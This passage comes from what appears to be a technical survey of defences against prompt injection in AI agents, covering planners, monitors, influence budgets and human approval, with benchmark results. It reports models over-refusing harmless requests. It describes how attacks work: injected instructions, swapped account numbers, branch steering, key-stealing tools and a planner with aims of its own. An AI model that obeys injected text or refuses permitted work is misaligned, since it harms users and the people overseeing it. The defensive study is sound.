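Ma and colleagues also divide tasks by how precisely the user specifies them. A fully specified request gives the action and every detail. In a second kind, the user gives the action but the agent must get some details from the content, as when the user asks it to pay a bill. In an "action-open" request, the user names no action and asks the agent to follow whatever instructions are in the content. Attacks succeeded much more often on action-open requests than on the other two kinds.

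The trade-off is worse than average scores suggest, because action-open requests are both the hardest for a fixed plan to complete and the ones where agents most need protection. On those requests, a plan-first defence avoids the danger mainly by failing the task. On a request to pay a bill, by contrast, the plan can complete the task and block extra actions, though an attacker may still be able to change the account number.

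### Training the model to resist

The main alternative is to let the agent change its plan, but train the model to ignore injected instructions. SecPO, from Chen and colleagues, is a strong recent example. It assumes that software marks the untrusted parts of the model's input.

Each training pair contains two responses to the same injected input, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the injected instruction. Ideally, the trained model would respond to an injected input exactly as the original model responds to the same input without the injection. Chen and colleagues cannot build this ideal model directly, but they can compute its answers on training examples by running the original model on the clean version of each input.

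Let x be the clean input and x′ the injected one. Let y₊ be the response that serves the user and y₋ the one that obeys the attacker. The model in training assigns probabilities π, and the original model assigns probabilities π₀. SecPO minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x′) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x′) / π₀(y₋ | x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the user's response over the attacker's. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, has the injected input x′ in all four places. This ties the new model to the original model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

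SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacking model tries up to 240 times to find an injection that works against the current version of the model, and the best injection goes into the training data. Chen and colleagues did this with a small Llama model and then reused the examples to train Qwen3.6-27B. None of the examples came from agent tasks.

The resulting Qwen model completed 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, or 71.7%, the same as before training. It handled the shoe task by finding a rating of 3.2, searching for alternatives and buying a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. None of the fixed attacks in AgentDyn or AgentDojo succeeded against it, while 22.0% and 26.9%, respectively, had succeeded against the original model. Its completion rate on AgentDyn was far higher than that of any of the four restrictive defences, although those tests used different models.

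A more secure model can still complete fewer tasks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Claude Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals. A model that refuses harmless requests hinders its user much as an overly strict monitor does, but its refusals are harder to predict from a written rule.

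SecPO's security is also a measured rate, which can change with the attack. When an attacker could make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases, the attacker eventually succeeded in 8.8% of them, compared with 81.3% for the original model and 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Many of the successful injections presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case from another benchmark, a project's documentation said that the tests would pass only if the agent created and ran extra code. The model did so and also finished its assigned task.

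Chen and colleagues write that stronger attacks may defeat their model, and they recommend combining it with other layers of defence. If an injection fools a SecPO model in an ordinary agent loop, the agent can use any tool it has, whereas CaMeL would still make only planned calls. For a task that a planner can write out in advance, a developer can use both, and a more resistant quarantined model would also be less likely to corrupt the values it supplies to the plan. For a data-dependent task, the developer has to rely on the model's resistance or find a way to let the plan change.

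## Ways to let a plan change while limiting untrusted influence

An agent can adapt to what it reads without letting an attacker choose whatever action they like. The planner can write many branches in advance and let the content determine which one runs. It can also choose one step at a time while software hides the tool outputs from it. An ordinary agent can depart from its plan when a second model judges that the departure serves the user. A monitor can also let the planner learn a few narrow facts about the content and track how much the planner has learned.

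### Branches written in advance

Operating a computer through its screen looks like a bad fit for a fixed plan. The planner doesn't know which windows are open, how a website is laid out or whether a cookie notice will cover the page. Foerster and colleagues nevertheless adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. They call the result CaMeL-NOVA, after its cycle of observation, verification and action:

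1. The plan asks a quarantined vision model to describe the screen.
2. A function named `verify_hypothesis` has a quarantined model compare the description with a prediction, such as that a cookie notice is visible.
3. The interpreter uses the answer to choose between branches that the planner has already written. One branch might click a button at coordinates supplied by the vision model.

The planner writes all of this before the run and never sees the answers. In one task, the user asked only to "browse the natural products database". The browser was already showing drugs.com, where the right page is several links deep. The plan first checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty search page. It then looks for a cookie notice, trying four descriptions of the notice's button and two ways of finding it. Next it looks for the site's own search box, and it searches the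 wider web only if the site's results seem irrelevant. Much of the plan comes from general advice in the planner's prompt, because most browser tasks need the same routines.

The plans are much larger than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on computer tasks, without NOVA | CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
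| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run, but they are still worth writing. On a set of 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, CaMeL solved 18.3% without NOVA and 58.3% with it.

The design preserves control-flow integrity because the agent takes only steps that the planner wrote, whatever the screen shows. But each question about the screen is an opportunity for Branch Steering, so a plan with 40 branches gives an attacker more opportunities than a plan with four.

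### What the OSWorld results mean

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They began by running three undefended agents once on each task, with a limit of 15 steps. UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can check automatically, OpenCUA solved 76 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109. Most of the tests of CaMeL-NOVA then used only tasks that one of these agents had already solved:

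| Tasks | Vision model | Solved in one attempt | Within three | Within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 that UI-TARS solved | UI-TARS | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| The same 60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.3% | 55.0% | 68.3% |
| The 76 that OpenCUA solved | OpenCUA | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| The 109 that Claude solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| All 339 | UI-TARS | 15.0% | 22.7% | Not tested |

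Each undefended agent scores 100% on its own set because the set contains only tasks it solved. The 56.9% in the fourth row therefore means that CaMeL-NOVA solved a little over half of the tasks Claude solved, but it had up to five attempts at each task, and Claude had one. With a single attempt, CaMeL-NOVA solved 28.4%. The 15-step limit also reduced the share of OSWorld tasks that Claude solved, which was 37.7% in these tests if tasks the benchmark can't check are counted as successes, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

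Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds assumes a selector that always picks the right plan. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper bound. They point out that the planner can write all five plans in parallel, because no plan depends on an earlier failure. But a real selector would have to choose before any plan runs, since a failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

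The reported 19% improvement for a small model, UI-TARS, has a similar problem, because CaMeL-NOVA had three attempts and the undefended agent had one. CaMeL-NOVA solved 29.0% of all 369 tasks, compared with 24.4% for the undefended agent. Both figures include the 30 tasks that the benchmark can't check. With one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 of the 339 checkable tasks and the undefended agent solved 60.

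These are still good results for a planner that can't see the screen, and they suggest that many computer tasks depend less on live feedback than it seems. The choice of planner also mattered more than the choice of vision model. On a set of 60 tasks, the three vision models finished within 3.3 points of each other after five attempts. On a set of 17 tasks, the number solved ranged from 4 to 12 across nine planners, and GPT-5 solved the most. Better planners should therefore make this approach more useful, but its main limit would remain, because no planner can write branches for steps that only an untrusted document specifies.

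### One step at a time with the outputs hidden

A planner that chooses each call after the previous one has run doesn't need to prepare for every screen. Foerster and colleagues also built a stepwise version based on FIDES, which hides tool outputs from the planner by storing them in variables. As long as the planner sees only the variables' names, an attacker cannot influence which calls it makes.

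This protection leaves the planner with nothing to adapt to. It can't branch as a CaMeL program can, because there is no program in which an interpreter could test a hidden value. Foerster and colleagues therefore let it read true-or-false answers, with a limit of five uses for any one variable. They also capped screen actions at 15 and total calls at 70. An attacker who controls the screen can still influence dozens of answers within those limits.

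The stepwise version used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while CaMeL-NOVA, which makes a single plan, used 1.88 times as many. On 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, the fees for commercial models were $76.07 for the stepwise version and $5.40 for CaMeL-NOVA.

Most of the difference comes from sending the planner the full history at every step. Suppose each call adds one unit of text to the history. After n calls, the planner has processed

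1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 units.

For 15 calls this is 120 units, and for 70 calls it is 2,485. Reusing earlier computation, as Codex does, would lower the price but not the number of tokens.

The extra tokens brought no clear benefit. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, the stepwise version solved 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% within five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for CaMeL-NOVA.

### A model that judges departures from the plan

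*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read tool outputs and propose any call. Before the agent reads any output, a planner lists the expected tools in order and writes a checklist for the arguments of each call. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a booking from London to New York would fail the checklist.

When the agent proposes a tool that doesn't fit the list, DRIFT runs it anyway if it only reads data. If the tool changes data or contacts someone else, a model called the validator judges whether the call fits the user's intent. An approved call runs and becomes part of the plan. Otherwise DRIFT asks the user, which the tests treat as a refusal. Another model, the isolator, checks each tool result before the agent reads it and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request.

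Li, Liu and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o mini and tested each version on AgentDojo:

| Version | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan and validator | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Plan, validator and isolator | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
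| Isolator alone | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

The validator recovered about three-quarters of the tasks that the fixed plan had lost, but it also let through more than twice as many attacks as the fixed plan did. Most of the recovered tasks had three or more calls, where completion under the fixed plan dropped sharply. Adding the isolator brought the attack success rate below the fixed plan's. The full system used about 2.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while CaMeL used 7.4 times as many in the same test.

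DRIFT's low attack success rate is not a guarantee like the one a strict plan gives. Under a strict plan, the set of permitted calls is fixed before the attacker's text arrives, so the guarantee covers every attack. With a validator, the set also includes any call that an attacker can get the validator to approve. A proof that assumes the worst about the models, as the fence theorem does, would have to assume that the validator approves everything, and nothing else in the design would then stop an injected payment. One wrong approval can also affect later steps, because the approved call joins the plan. Calls that only read data need no approval, even though a web request can carry private data in its URL.

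Li, Liu and colleagues also tested two attacks adapted to DRIFT, which raised the attack success rate to only about 2%. Both attacks targeted the isolator, so the results are weak evidence about how well the validator would withstand a direct attack.

### Scoring a departure

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Control Architecture (CCA)*, rely less on the judging model. Their planner writes a graph of expected calls and records where each argument should come from. Software runs a call if it matches the graph and its arguments come from the user's request or an approved earlier step. An adjudicator scores any other call, and if it approves the call, the software adds it to the graph.

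A version of the system called SIEVE computes the score as

S = 0.1 × S_sem + 0.7 × S_causal + 0.1 × S_prov + 0.1 × (1 − S_risk).

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. S_sem measures how similar the agent's stated reason for the call is to the user's request. S_causal is a model's rating of how necessary the call is, S_prov is the trust placed in the source that prompted it, and S_risk is a fixed rating of how much harm the tool could do. SIEVE blocks a call that scores 0.5 or less, approves one that scores at least 0.8, and asks the user about anything in between.

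With these weights, the judging model's necessity rating has the most influence on the score. A tool that transfers money has the highest risk rating, 1.0, but this lowers the score by only 0.1. Suppose the model rates a transfer as fully necessary, the stated reason scores 0.8 for similarity and the source scores 0.5 for trust. The total is 0.08 + 0.7 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.83, so SIEVE makes the transfer without asking the user. The judging model also reads the agent's recent history, which may contain the attacker's text.

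Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads. The comparison includes IPIGuard, which allows only read-only additions to its plan:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33.1% |
| IPIGuard | 42.5% | 2.81% |
| DRIFT | 82.5% | 6.56% |
| SIEVE | 97.5% | 5.94% |

SIEVE completed more than twice as many tasks as IPIGuard, but about twice as many attacks succeeded against SIEVE. When an attacking model used the scoring rule to rewrite the injections, the attack success rate rose to 7.5%.

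Liang and colleagues examined all 19 attacks that had succeeded with the original injections and found the same cause in each. The user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event. The attacker had changed the event's description to an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and the adjudicator approved it. A better adjudicator might not have helped, because it would have had no information to distinguish the false description from a real one.

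### Label creep

One way to handle a changing plan is to ask a model to judge each action. Tracking the influence of untrusted data with labels, as FIDES does, would be stricter, but it works poorly when a planner keeps making new decisions. This is less of a problem in an ordinary program, where a branch has an end and the steps after it don't have to inherit the label of its condition.

A planner that decides again after every observation never reaches the end of such a branch, so all its later calls would have to inherit the label of every observation it has read. This buildup of labels, called label creep, would soon cause a policy that requires trusted decisions to block all of those calls.

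*Trident* avoids it by not passing labels through the planner's decisions. Instead, its system, also called Trident, limits how much the planner can learn from untrusted content over the whole task. The system still labels the values that go into a call.

### The caterer's email in Trident

In the example with the caterer's invoice and requests, the user's manager, Jane, has forwarded the email. The user also tells the agent to pay from the team account and let Jane know when it has finished.

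Trident divides the work among three models. The planner chooses actions but never reads raw untrusted text. The data model reads the email and answers questions about it, but has no tools and starts each answer with an empty context. The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the tool definitions and a root policy. An administrator writes the root policy in advance, and nobody can change it during the task. The policy model doesn't see the planner's requests, because untrusted answers may have influenced them. A monitor, which is ordinary software, checks the output of all three models.

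The task then proceeds as follows:

1. Before anyone reads the email, the policy model writes rules that allow the agent to read it and reply to Jane. It also selects two policy templates, which are rules with a blank. One allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account, provided that the account comes from the company's vendor records. The other allows a message to the contact on the same record.
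2. The planner requests the email and receives only a handle, a name that stands for the sealed text.
3. The planner sends the data model a form with four questions. The planner may see whether the email contains an invoice and which of three vendors on file sent it. The amount and a draft reply come back sealed.
4. The planner looks up the vendor. The monitor copies the account and contact from the record into the templates, which makes both rules active.
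5. The planner proposes a payment to that account with the sealed amount. The monitor checks the account and the cap, makes the payment and marks the rule as used.
6. The planner sends the caterer the drafted reply and tells Jane that the work is done.

The monitor checks the templates when the task starts, and the check covers every value that could fill the blanks. No model therefore has to write or judge a new rule when the blanks are filled in later.

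Suppose the attacker adds a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed, and another asking for the list of attendees with their dietary needs. If the planner proposes a payment to the new account, the monitor blocks it because the account comes from the email instead of a vendor record. It also blocks any attempt to send the list to an address that isn't on file. The attacker can still change the amount, up to the cap, because no trusted record includes the cost of the lunch. The attacker might also be able to make the planner pay a different vendor on file.

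Some legitimate calls won't fit the rules. For example, the caterer might also ask for a small damage fee, which would require a second payment. If such a call satisfies the root policy, the monitor shows it to the user, with each argument and that argument's label. Approval covers that exact call once and leaves the rules unchanged, so the same call would need approval again. If a call breaks the root policy, the monitor refuses it without asking the user.

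### Counting what the planner learns

The planner may see an answer only if its form limits it to a finite set of values. The monitor charges each answer to an influence budget, β, according to the number of values it could have taken:

| Question | What the planner sees | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the email contain an invoice? | Yes or no | 1 |
| Which of k categories fits? | One category | log₂ k |
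| Which of n candidates matches? | One candidate or none | log₂ (n + 1) |
| How many are there, up to N? | A number from 0 to N | log₂ (N + 1) |
| What is the amount? | A handle | 0 |

Identifying the caterer among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of budget. The planner can also learn from whether a call or question succeeds, so the monitor deducts one bit from a separate feedback budget, σ, whenever hidden data might affect that outcome. Neither deduction depends on the actual answer. Once a budget runs out, the planner can learn nothing more that would require a deduction from it.

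The budgets limit how many courses a run can take. An observable trace records the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that run, but not the contents of sealed values. Fix the user's request, the policies, the user's responses to approval requests and all the random choices of the models. Whatever the attacker writes, the number of possible traces is then at most

2^(β + σ).

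To see why, suppose the monitor gives m replies and the i-th reply can take nᵢ values. The monitor counts at least log₂ nᵢ bits for that reply, and the total cannot exceed β + σ. The replies can therefore combine in at most n₁ × n₂ × … × nₘ ≤ 2^(β + σ) ways, and each combination leads to a single trace because everything else is fixed. The same limit holds when the planner chooses its questions based on earlier replies.

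With β = 3 and σ = 1, the planner might see three yes-or-no answers and learn whether one call succeeded. The answers have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations and the call has two outcomes, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 traces. If both budgets are zero, there is only one trace, and the attacker has no more influence over the choice of steps than with a fixed plan.

*Trident* includes Lean-checked proofs of this bound and of a second guarantee that every call satisfies the root policy. Both results hold even if the models misbehave, but they assume that each tool's description accurately lists what the tool reads and changes, and that sources marked as trusted are trustworthy.

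### Why a few traces can still include a harmful one

The bound limits the number of possible traces, regardless of what happens in them. One bit allows two traces, and if one is harmful, an attacker who controls the yes-or-no answer can choose it, as with the hotel booking. A rule against the harmful call would prevent this, but a smaller budget would help only if it were too small to allow the question.

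The bound also doesn't cover sealed values. If the amount stays sealed, a run that pays $400 and one that pays $4,000 can have the same trace, so only the cap limits the difference. Labels can also miss some untrusted influence. If a call satisfies the root policy but not the task's rules, the monitor approves it without asking the user when all its arguments are trusted, even though untrusted answers may have influenced the planner's decision to propose it.

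Useful tasks also need far more than four bits. In one test run, the agent used 10.8 bits of influence and 4 bits of feedback to compare two suppliers' offers and pay the supplier that could deliver on time. On ReplanInject, the median run used between 19 and 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and between 5 and 10 bits of feedback. The lowest figures, 19 and 5, add up to 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million traces.

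No run in the main tests reached the budgets, so the results come from the sealed text, the rules and the user's approvals. *Trident* estimates the effect of tighter budgets by replaying the recorded runs with both budgets capped at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, completion under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and the attack success rate fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. The replay may underestimate completion, because a planner that knows its remaining budget could ask fewer questions.

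### Results on ReplanInject

ReplanInject has 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 22 of them, the user names the action, and content the agent reads settles a condition or a choice. In 18, the content determines which actions to take, as with the caterer. Three tasks ask the agent to follow a document, and two name every action in advance. Each injection is in content that the agent has to read, so a defence can't do well by ignoring that content. Combining each task with two attacker goals and four injection styles gives 360 attacked runs, which *Trident* repeats three times for each model.

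| Model | Completed under attack, no defence | Attack success rate, no defence | Completed under attack, Trident | Attack success rate, Trident with every request approved | Approval requests per attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 68.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 12.9% | 64.4% | 3.4% | 1.18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 62.5% | 55.2% | 4.8% | 1.25 |
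| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 26.0% | 74.2% | 3.9% | 1.08 |

No attack would have succeeded if the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. The completion figures also depend on approvals, because every legitimate request was granted in the tests. With at most one approval per run, Trident completed 48.1% to 59.2% of attacked runs.

CaMeL completed less than 10% of attacked runs with the two models it was tested with. Progent, which reads tool results when updating its policies, completed fewer attacked runs than Trident with every model, and between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks against it succeeded when the tests approved every update. FIDES with user approvals did better than Trident with Claude Sonnet 4.5, completing 75.2% of attacked runs. However, it asked for approval 1.46 times per run, and in 90% of its runs the planner read free text derived from untrusted data, after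 which the user's review was the only check on the planner's calls.

Trident was least reliable on the kind of task it was designed for, in which the content determines the actions. On the 18 tasks of this kind, it completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs. These tasks also accounted for most of the successful attacks, because the attacker's call looked like one more request from the caterer. On the three tasks that ask the agent to follow a document, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the tests approved every request.

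Most of the failures seem to come from model errors rather than from hiding the text. *Trident* examines 48 failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18, the data model answered wrongly or the planner stopped too soon. Only one failed because the planner needed text that Trident had sealed. Stronger models might therefore complete many more of these tasks under the same restrictions. *Trident* deliberately excludes the newest models from its tests because they resist this kind of attack even without a defence.

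Trident costs more than the other defences, at $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for the undefended agent. An average run took 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An administrator also has to write the root policy and the templates. With GPT-4.1, a generic root policy that allowed every read and required a task rule or an approval for every change did nearly as well. Under this policy, the agent completed 52.5% of attacked runs, and 5.8% of attacks succeeded when every approval request was granted.

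### Adding permitted targets to a running program

Control-flow integrity (CFI) has a similar problem when a program loads new code. MCFI, the predecessor of πCFI, keeps type information with each separately compiled library. When the program loads a library, trusted run-time code combines this information with the program's own and updates the table of permitted targets. Trident's templates follow the same principle, because trusted software relies on rules and records that the attacker can't change when it extends what the agent may do. The templates also resemble the edges that πCFI activates during a run.

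A web browser like Microsoft Edge is closer to an agent that replans, because the JavaScript it compiles can come from any website. An attacker can therefore influence which targets Edge adds to its permitted set, but ordinary software adds them by fixed rules. In DRIFT, a language model extends the plan, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it.

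## Whether the planner can be trusted, and what human approval adds

Enforcement keeps an agent to its plan even if the planner misunderstood the task. In the SWE-agent runs that Liu and colleagues examined, agents were free to depart from their plans, but they still did worse at fixing bugs with a poor plan than with no plan. Enforcement would probably make a poor plan more harmful, because the agent could no longer recover by ignoring it.

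### How a plan goes wrong from the start

The planner may misread the request. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an assistant that was asked to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The model put both transactions into one step of its plan. The assistant turned each step into a single call, so it missed one of the transactions.

Text that the user has pasted into the request from a website may also contain an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a context-minimisation pattern that deletes the request after planning. This protects later steps but cannot repair a plan that the pasted text has already influenced. Label checks don't help much either, because they normally treat everything in the request as trusted.

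Tool descriptions are a third source of bad plans, as the ride-fare apps tested against ACE showed. Many agents now find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to outside services. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority verifies that the descriptions of these tools are complete. A tool can also do things its description leaves out. Qu and colleagues give the example of an image generator with hidden code that steals the user's login keys. A monitor would allow the planned call to generate an image, and the hidden code would steal the keys during that call. In one real campaign, attackers placed more than 1,000 malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a public collection for the agent OpenClaw.

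Finally, a planner might have aims of its own, a possibility the usual threat model excludes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* lists the user, the planner and the tools as trusted, and attributes the same assumption to FIDES and CaMeL. Labels would offer only partial protection against such a planner, because values it writes into the plan count as trusted. If the planner wrote an outsider's address into an email step, a rule requiring a trusted recipient would accept the address, but a rule about who may read the attached file could still block the email.

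### Security rules written by small models

Ordinary planning errors are easier to measure. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested four defences in which the agent's own model writes something that software then enforces. It ran 929 AgentDojo attacks on each of 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters.

Attacks got past Progent's policies with 14 of the models, IPIGuard's graphs with 13, and DRIFT's expected calls and checklists with 11. The four models with no successful attacks under DRIFT each completed less than 10% of their tasks under attack, so they were safe mainly because they did little. Progent's policies were also sometimes too strict. They blocked 25% to 77% of the attempted calls that would have changed something, depending on the model, and the agents completed fewer tasks even without attacks.

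Only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it failed in a different way. With eight of the models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program. With Granite-4.2-8B, 68% did, because the model returned no code. Other models made format or syntax errors that remained after up to ten repair attempts.

Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. Larger models followed injected instructions more often, and their policies did not offset this. CaMeL did benefit from larger models within the Gemma 4 family, where the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3%.

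These attack counts can include attacks that succeeded despite a faultless initial policy or graph, because in both Progent and IPIGuard a model also makes decisions after reading untrusted content. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, so the results apply mainly to agents that run on a user's own machine, not to those based on the strongest commercial models.

### Rules derived from tool definitions

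Xu and colleagues conclude that a model should not write the rules that restrict it. In their system, CapLite, ordinary software derives the rules from the tools' names, descriptions and parameter definitions. CapLite treats a tool as read-only if its name and description both begin with a verb such as "get" or "search", and as a writing tool if either begins with a verb such as "send", "delete" or "pay". It rejects any tool that fits neither category.

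A run then has four stages:

1. **Commit.** The planner sees only the request and the tool documentation, and lists up to ten calls. Nothing can add, remove or reorder the writing calls after this point.
2. **Read.** A model makes up to ten read-only calls and can adapt them to what it finds.
3. **Fill in.** A model chooses values for the blanks from a list that software has extracted from the results. For a recipient, amount, account, file or web address, the list includes only values that also appear in the request. In a separate call, the same model writes free text, such as the body of an email.
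4. **Check.** Before each writing call, software confirms that every such value exactly matches one in the request. A request that mentions 100 does not permit a payment of 1.

If the agent needs an account number that appears only in an invoice, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. The tests left these questions unanswered and counted the runs as failures. The averages across all 15 models were as follows:

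| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

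CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with 18% of the tokens, but it completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Planning errors were the largest cause of its failures. In 43% of its failures without attacks, the planner had committed to the wrong writing calls or left out one that the task needed. Unanswered questions to the user caused only 8% to 12% of failures.

Both restrictions contributed to security. In tests on eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when Xu and colleagues removed the final check and the matching filter on values, and 53 succeeded when they let the planner add writing calls after reading. The zero in the table excludes attacks that only try to put a sentence in the agent's final answer. CapLite does not prevent those attacks, and an attacker can also change dates and the text of messages.

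CapLite would limit a planner with its own aims more than label checks do, because the planner could not add a recipient the user had not mentioned. It could still misuse what the user did mention, for example by deleting a file that the user wanted to share. CapLite does not protect against malicious text that the user pastes into the request, since an attacker's account number there would count as one the user had stated. It also relies on accurate tool definitions, because a tool that sends data could pass as read-only if its name and description both began with "get".

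### Counting approvals

When software cannot tell whether a call is safe, most designs ask the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two measures of how often this happens. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks, and let vᵢ be the number of calls in task i that the policy does not allow without approval. Then

human-in-the-loop load = the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks,

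TCR@k = (the number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

TCR stands for task completion rate, so TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no approvals. The paper argues that earlier evaluations were unfair to strict defences because they compared a defended agent that received no approvals with an undefended agent that could act freely. Real products usually ask for approval before consequential actions.

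The paper also introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid steps that would need approval. These are the AgentDojo results with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | When it asks for approval | Human-in-the-loop load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | When a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
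| FIDES | When a label check fails | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | When a label check fails, or to endorse data | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, a strict defence makes an agent more independent. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with o4-mini. It reduced the load from 36.8 to 19.2 but completed slightly fewer tasks.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data instead of approving each call based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a mistaken endorsement could let an attacker control all ten actions.

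The measures assume that people grant legitimate requests and refuse harmful ones. The paper acknowledges that frequent requests can make people approve without thinking. It also notes that policy checks can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. A call can satisfy every policy even when the model has misunderstood the task.

### How well people judge single actions

Hossain and colleagues tested this assumption with 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests from an agent. The share of unsafe requests they approved depended on what they could see:

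| Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

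The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in everyday use, where far fewer than half of requests are attacks and people have less reason to be suspicious.

Most products give users little information when asking for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

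Setting rules in advance did not solve the problem in an experiment by Yan. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action individually. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

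Dongol compared Tool Approval with Call Approval and showed that approving an exact call is safer than approving the next use of a tool.

### How well people judge plans

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one and lets the user see how the steps fit together. However, if the plan leaves some values blank until it runs, the user can see that the agent will pay the account named on Acme's invoice, but not whether an attacker has changed the account number.

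He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested plan review with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, a very old model by current standards. Participants worked on six simulated tasks, three with a good plan and three with a flawed one. Some could edit the plan, some could supervise each step, some could do both, and some neither.

Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who could not edit the currency plan, 89% of one group and 80% of the other expected it to work, but it never did. The study's scoring is harsh in other cases. For example, it counted trust in a credit-card plan as misplaced because the plan had flaws, even though the assistant completed that task correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs.

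Editing helped with the currency plan, but only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got the correct result. On the three tasks with a flawless plan, editing lowered the average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Taking part in planning also increased mental demand and frustration. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-3.5, but their remaining errors may be harder for a reviewer to notice.

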